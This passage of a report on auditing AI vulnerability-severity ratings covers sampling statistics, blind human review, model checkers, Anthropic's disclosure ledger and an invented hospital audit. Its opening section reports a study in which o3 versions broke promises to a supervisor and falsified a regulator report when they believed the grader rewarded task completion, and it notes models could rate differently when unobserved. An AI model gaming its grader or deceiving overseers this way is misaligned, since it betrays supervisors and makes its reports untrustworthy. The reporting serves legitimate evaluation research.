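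A more capable model might also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents about what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and leadership that wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the two.

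Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. The late version also followed the grader more in harmless habits, such as choosing single or double quotation marks in code. On some coding tasks the increase was small or uncertain.

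The results from Højmark and colleagues bear on how a company should train a rating model, although they didn't test severity ratings and the versions they studied were not the finished product. If the grader confirms severe ratings too readily, a model of this kind could over-rate flaws even when it can tell they are minor. It could also rate carefully when it expects someone to check and differently when it doesn't.

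### OpenAI's figures for Codex Security

OpenAI reports less over-rating in Codex Security, its commercial tool that searches code for flaws, which left private testing in March 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The company says that during the test period, the share of findings with over-reported severity fell by more than 90 percent and false positives fell by more than 50 percent. It also says that in one case, repeated scans of the same code produced 84 percent less "noise".

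These figures are hard to interpret because the announcement gives no starting rates. A 90 percent reduction could be a fall from 50 percent of findings to 5 percent, or from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The announcement also doesn't state who decided that a rating was too high, or how often ratings were too low. A tool that lowered every rating by one tier would also wrongly rate far fewer findings as severe, but it would underrate serious flaws more often.

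It is also unclear whether training produced the improvement. OpenAI credits better information about each project and automated attempts to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment. The tool writes a threat model, which describes what the software does, what it trusts and where it is exposed, and uses it to judge severity. The threat model supplies facts that fine-tuning on short descriptions can't.

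When a user changes the criticality rating of a finding, Codex Security can also use the change to revise the threat model for later scans. A correction based on knowledge of the system should improve later ratings, but a user who lowers ratings to shorten a queue will cause the tool to under-rate similar findings. Users can read and edit the threat model, so they may be able to find and remove such an error, which would be much harder if it were in a model's weights.

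## Auditing a model that rates vulnerabilities

An organization that relies on a model's ratings needs to know how often they are wrong on its own software, whatever the developer reports about training. To find out, an auditor samples ratings the model has already given, has people rate the same flaws, and works out the consequences of the differences.

### Start from the decision

The auditor should first find out how people use the ratings, because some errors don't affect what they do. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days if a flaw is Critical or High and after 45 days otherwise, so confusing Critical with High doesn't change the target. In the November comparison between Claude and the outside firms, only 95 of the 225 disagreements were between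 a rating of High or above and one of Medium or below. A team that calls staff in at night for every Critical flaw would instead need to count the disagreements in the same table over whether a flaw was Critical.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should also write down how much harm each kind of error would cause and what the pass mark is. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to choose a mark that the model has already met.

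### Drawing the cases

The auditor should choose cases recent enough that their ratings can't have been in the model's training data. The cases should be drawn at random from every category the model assigns, including flaws it rated Low and reports it dismissed as false or irrelevant.

The reports a model rejects can include many real defects. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, twelve models searched a program for defects and then reviewed their own reports. They rejected 1,232 reports, but a later review, which used other models and working attacks, judged 680 of these to be real. Many of the 680 duplicated findings that the same model had kept. Without duplicates, the models kept 3,979 real defects and rejected 455, about 10 percent of the total. These counts include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98 percent of the real defects it had found,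 while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77 percent.

If the auditor takes the same number of cases from every group, small groups will count too much in the overall result unless the auditor weights each group's error rate by its share of all ratings. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this weighting on GPT-5.5's answers to thousands of exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the weighted estimate of accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points when they checked equal numbers from each group, and by 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. Proportional sampling is therefore better for a single overall figure, but an audit usually needs a separate answer for each decision, so each group needs enough cases of its own.

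### How many cases are enough

Suppose the auditor expects that about 30 percent of the model's High and Critical ratings are too high, and wants to measure the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The standard formula uses 1.96, the number of standard errors that covers 95 percent of a normal distribution:

Cases = 1.96² × 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) / 0.05² = 322.7, which rounds up to **323**

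The margin is squared, so precision gets expensive quickly:

| Margin of error | Cases needed for a rate near 30% |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 |
| 5 points | 323 |
| 2.5 points | 1,291 |

These numbers apply to each rate separately, so an auditor who wants a 5-point margin of error for both Critical and High needs about 323 cases of each. If the auditor only wants to describe 1,000 existing ratings, not predict future ones, 245 cases are enough.

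Serious flaws among dismissed reports should be rare, and rare errors need a different calculation. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no misses in 300 random cases would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5 percent. So if the auditor checks 300 dismissed cases and finds no misses, the rate is probably below 1 percent. A quick version of this is to divide 3 by the number of cases. Even one miss raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent, and two raise it to 2.1 percent.

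A good model can also easily fail a test of 300 cases. A model with a true miss rate of 0.2 percent, well inside the limit, has only a 55 percent chance of missing none of them. With 1,000 cases, the auditor can allow up to four misses and still conclude that the rate is below 1 percent. The same model would pass that test 95 percent of the time.

### Rating without seeing the model's answer

Two analysts should then rate each case without seeing the model's rating or each other's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labeled text, some of them with suggestions from a model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people adopted them often enough to shift the overall distribution of labels toward the model's. Grading a model against those labels raised its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels. Security analysts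 may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, but hiding the model's rating takes almost no effort.

An auditor can use the second analyst's ratings to judge how much disagreement is normal. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labeled 320 chatbot responses and a second expert independently labeled 100 of them. On one hard question, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between a model and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. The model therefore agreed with the first expert almost as much as the second expert did, though 0.52 alone would look poor. The same design could save an auditor money, since the second analyst would rate less than a third of the cases.

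When the analysts disagree, a third person can settle the case, preferably with new evidence. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* grades evidence on a six-level scale whose lowest level is a model's unverified report. An attack that works on the vulnerable code but fails on the patched code is at the second-highest level, below confirmation by a maintainer or a CVE record. If a case remains in dispute, the auditor can calculate the result both ways.

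Someone should confirm each apparent miss before it counts, because the analysts may be wrong. If they call 1 percent of harmless dismissed flaws serious, 300 cases will produce about three false misses, enough for a perfect model to fail the audit.

The auditor can then compare the ratings, counting over-ratings and under-ratings separately, and should repeat the audit whenever the model or the prompt changes. Two audits that use different sets of 323 cases can measure a change in a 30 percent rate only to within about 7 percentage points. Having the old and new versions rate the same fixed set of flaws usually gives a more precise comparison.

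### Checking the prose

A model can give the right score with a misleading explanation, so the audit should cover both. The auditor can split a sample of explanations into factual claims and look for evidence for each one in the advisory, the code or the inventory. Models do invent details. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) asked ChatGPT to write advisories from CVE identifiers alone, and the descriptions were often totally different from the originals. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) documents invented indicators of attack in models' threat reports and concludes that checking them usually requires an outside database because a model's own knowledge isn't reliable enough.

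To find what the model left out, the auditor has to start from the source, list the facts that matter to the decision, and look for each one in the model's text. Tracing the model's claims back to sources can't reveal these omissions. *DeepFaith* (2026) summarizes research by Kramer and colleagues, which found that incident summaries written entirely by models often left out key details and added errors, and that summaries were more reliable when people took part.

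To check confidence words, the auditor collects every statement containing a word such as "likely" and counts how many turned out to be true. With 100 statements, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If 40 were true, the plausible range is 30 to 50 percent, below the 55 percent at which "likely" starts on the US intelligence scale. Rarer words may never appear often enough to test, and the differences between them may mean little anyway. Liu and Cohan found that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked its phrases by confidence fairly consistently from one task to another (a correlation of 0.86), but the correlation fell to 0.39 when they left out sentences with no hedge. An auditor with few statements could instead compare hedged statements with unhedged ones.

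Summaries for executives need a separate check because shortening a text tends to remove its caveats. The best evidence comes from summaries of scientific papers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) gives examples of models turning a limited finding into a general claim or a recommendation. When the prompt asked for accuracy, the odds of an overgeneralized summary were 1.9 times as high as with a simple prompt (plausible range 1.1 to 3.3). *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that this happens partly because models interpret general statements more broadly than their writers may have intended.

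A model's judgment can also depend on which part of a document it reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. Similarly, a model that writes an executive summary from the first paragraph of an advisory might present the claims more strongly than one that reads the whole advisory. No study here tested security summaries for executives, so an auditor should test them directly by collecting reports with a caveat that would change what the reader should do and counting how many summaries keep it.

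### Whether a second model can do the checking

Having another model do the checking could save analysts' time, the main expense of an audit, but how well this works depends on the evidence that model has. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a model judged whether attack programs written by other models had succeeded, using the results of running them. It recognized 451 of 464 successes and wrongly accepted four failures. On one set of attacks, a strict automatic rule missed 56 of 106 successes, while the model missed seven.

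Access to the code can help too. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes a test program in which an attacker's text seemed to reach a database query. A model that only read the code reported a flaw. An AI agent with tools worked out that a condition in the program was always true, so the text could never reach the query. But such agents often confirmed a different security problem from the one they were supposed to check.

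Even many models can agree on something false if they have no test to run. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used more than 80 AI agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw that would have let an attacker decrypt messages. Then another agent compiled the software and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw didn't exist. In a different project, the agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw because they concluded that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to look for a smaller file, found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough, and the flaw now has a CVE record.

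In the same project, reviewing agents lowered the severity rating in eight of nine cases. But they had instructions to attack each claim, so this doesn't show that the original ratings were too high. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a report can bias the model checking it, and has its checker trace the attack through the code and try it where possible.

A checker's mistakes can be corrected for statistically if people first measure how often it makes them. Let s be the share of correct ratings that the checker approves, a the share of wrong ratings that it approves, and q the share of all ratings that it approves. Then

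True accuracy = (q − a) / (s − a)

Suppose a checker approves 90 percent of correct ratings and 40 percent of wrong ones, and approves 75 percent of a model's ratings overall. The model's true accuracy is then (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 70 percent.

People have to rate many cases to measure s and a. By Choi and colleagues' formulas, reaching a 5-point margin with this checker would take about 780 human ratings, compared with 323 if people audited the model directly. A much better checker, which approved 95 percent of correct ratings and only 5 percent of wrong ones, would need about 90. The estimates of 780 and 90 leave out the resources needed to run the checker and to find enough wrong ratings to test it on.

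Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's exam answers. Of the 56 pairs, only six would have saved human ratings on one exam, and none would have on another. High accuracy was a poor guide to whether a checker would save ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but approving every answer would have been right 81 percent of the time, and using Sonnet 5 as the checker would have taken four times as many human ratings as a direct audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that corrections for a checker's errors can become unstable when people have rated only a few cases.

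There is less evidence from security, and *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how well models verify the findings of security scanners. For now, a second model is best used for narrow checks, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the advisory, and for suggesting extra cases for people to examine. It shouldn't replace the random sample that people rate.

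### Anthropic's ledger as a public record

Most companies don't publish their models' ratings. Anthropic's disclosure ledger is an exception, and parts of its design would suit an audit. For each finding, Anthropic prepares a document that describes the flaw and includes the steps to reproduce it and its severity ratings. It then publishes a hash of the document, a string of characters calculated from the text. Changing one character of the document changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash.

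The ledger can therefore list a flaw without helping attackers, even before the maintainer knows about it. Once Anthropic has sent its report, the ledger also shows the severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, it shows the project's name and the type of bug as well, and Anthropic normally publishes the document. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the document hasn't changed.

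The ledger can hold three ratings of each flaw, from Claude, a security firm and the software's maintainer. According to Anthropic, Claude gave its rating when it first analyzed the finding, before any outside review. There is a firm's rating only if a firm reviewed the finding, and a maintainer's only if the maintainer provided one. Anthropic doesn't state whether the firms see Claude's rating before giving their own, which an auditor would need to know.

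A hash can show that a document hasn't changed since Anthropic published the hash, but it doesn't verify the "date committed", which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date Anthropic calculated the hash. Any field that was unknown or left out at the time is blank in the document. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date. Outsiders can't use withdrawals to count Claude's mistakes, because the finding may have been wrong, it may have duplicated a known issue, or Anthropic may have edited the document and given it a new hash.

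The dashboard that accompanies the ledger gave these totals on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of what they reviewed, which Anthropic calls the true-positive rate. Anthropic cautions that the rate includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers won't fix, perhaps because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code, and that a firm may have made a mistake. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. No outside firm has reviewed the other 31,590 candidates, 83 percent of the total.

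Under Anthropic's policy, a human researcher generally confirms findings before Anthropic reports them. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without the firms' check, and according to the dashboard, these may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

Garrity found in September that the dashboard counted 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Some of the difference may come from findings whose details were still secret. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its own, and it explained the change publicly.

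Garrity's more serious criticism, the lack of CVSS vectors, still applied in November. The ledger rated flaws only as Critical, High, Medium or Low, and Anthropic's list of what the hashed documents contain doesn't mention a vector. Two of the published titles include CVSS scores, 9.1 and 9.8. In a case described by Help Net Security, Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as Critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. If both sides had published vectors, readers could have seen whether they disagreed about the privileges required, the damage or both.

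### Who could run an audit

The organization that uses the model knows its own systems and costs, so it can best judge whether an error matters. But the staff who chose the model may not want to find that it performs badly. An outside security firm is more independent, provided its fee doesn't depend on the result. Public bodies could compare several products on the same flaws. Anthropic says that the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group METR have tested its models, so arrangements for giving outsiders access already exist.

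Any of these auditors would need the complete list of the model's ratings, including dismissed reports, as well as the text the model was given, the prompt and the exact model version. They would also need the source code or a test copy of the affected systems to settle disputes. Most importantly, the auditor has to choose the sample, because if the developer chooses it, nobody can tell whether the results apply to the other ratings.

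To let an auditor check a model's ratings, a developer could publish a hash of each rating as the model gives it, including Low ratings and dismissals. The auditor would pick hashes at random, and the developer would privately reveal the matching documents. The hashes would prevent the developer from swapping in better ratings, and unpatched flaws would stay secret. Anthropic's ledger can't support such an audit yet, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

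### An audit report on an invented system

The hospital group, the system and all the figures below are invented. The pass marks come from comparing the cost of an error with the cost of having a person check every rating of that kind. If a needless emergency patch costs $500 and a check costs $150, checking every urgent rating saves money only when more than 30 percent (150 / 500) of those ratings are too high.

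> **Audit of TriageAid 3, April to September 2026 (invented example)**
>
> **Decision.** The hospital group patches flaws rated High or Critical within three days and flaws rated Medium or Low at the monthly update. It takes no action on dismissed flaws.
>
> **Method.** The auditor drew 923 of the system's 20,000 ratings at random from these three groups. Two analysts rated each flaw without seeing the system's answer. They agreed on the action for 838 flaws (91 percent), and a third analyst settled the other 85. An engineer confirmed every apparent miss. The auditor also compared 150 executive summaries with the full reports. The work cost about $21,500.
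>
> | Error | Cost of a check | Cost of an error | Break-even rate |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | High or Critical rating is too high | $150 (on-call analyst, day or night) | $500 (needless emergency patch) | 30% |
> | Medium or Low rating is too low | $10 (six minutes in office hours) | $500 (added risk during a month's wait) | 2% |
> | Dismissed flaw is serious | $10 | $1,000 (0.5% chance of a $200,000 break-in) | 1% |
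> | Summary omits a caveat that would change the action | $10 | $500 (wrong action) | 2% |
>
> **Rule.** The system passes a check if the upper 95 percent limit is below the break-even rate, and fails if the measured rate is above it. A result in between needs a larger sample, which costs far less than relying on a bad system for six months.
>
> | Error | Found in sample | Rate | 95% limits | Estimated total | Result |
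> |---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | High or Critical rating is too high | 71 of 323 | 22% | 17.5–26.5% | 220 of 1,000 | Pass |
> | Medium or Low rating is too low | 1 of 300 | 0.3% | Below 1.6% | 10 of 3,000 | Pass |
> | Dismissed flaw is serious | 2 of 300 | 0.7% | Below 2.1% | 107 of 16,000 | Undecided |
> | Summary omits a key caveat | 9 of 150 | 6% | 3–11% | 60 of 1,000 | Fail |
>
> **Dismissed flaws.** Both misses were in laboratory software that was missing from the inventory. The hospital group will correct the inventory, and the auditor will then check 1,000 newly dismissed flaws and accept up to four misses. This will cost $20,000, compared with $160,000 to review all 16,000. Until then, analysts will review every dismissed flaw that could affect a system connected to the internet.
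>
> **Summaries.** Software will copy the "What is unknown" entry from each full report into its summary. The system will pass this check when a new sample of 150 summaries has no missing caveats.
>
> **Expiry.** These results expire on March 31, 2027, or earlier if the model or prompt changes.
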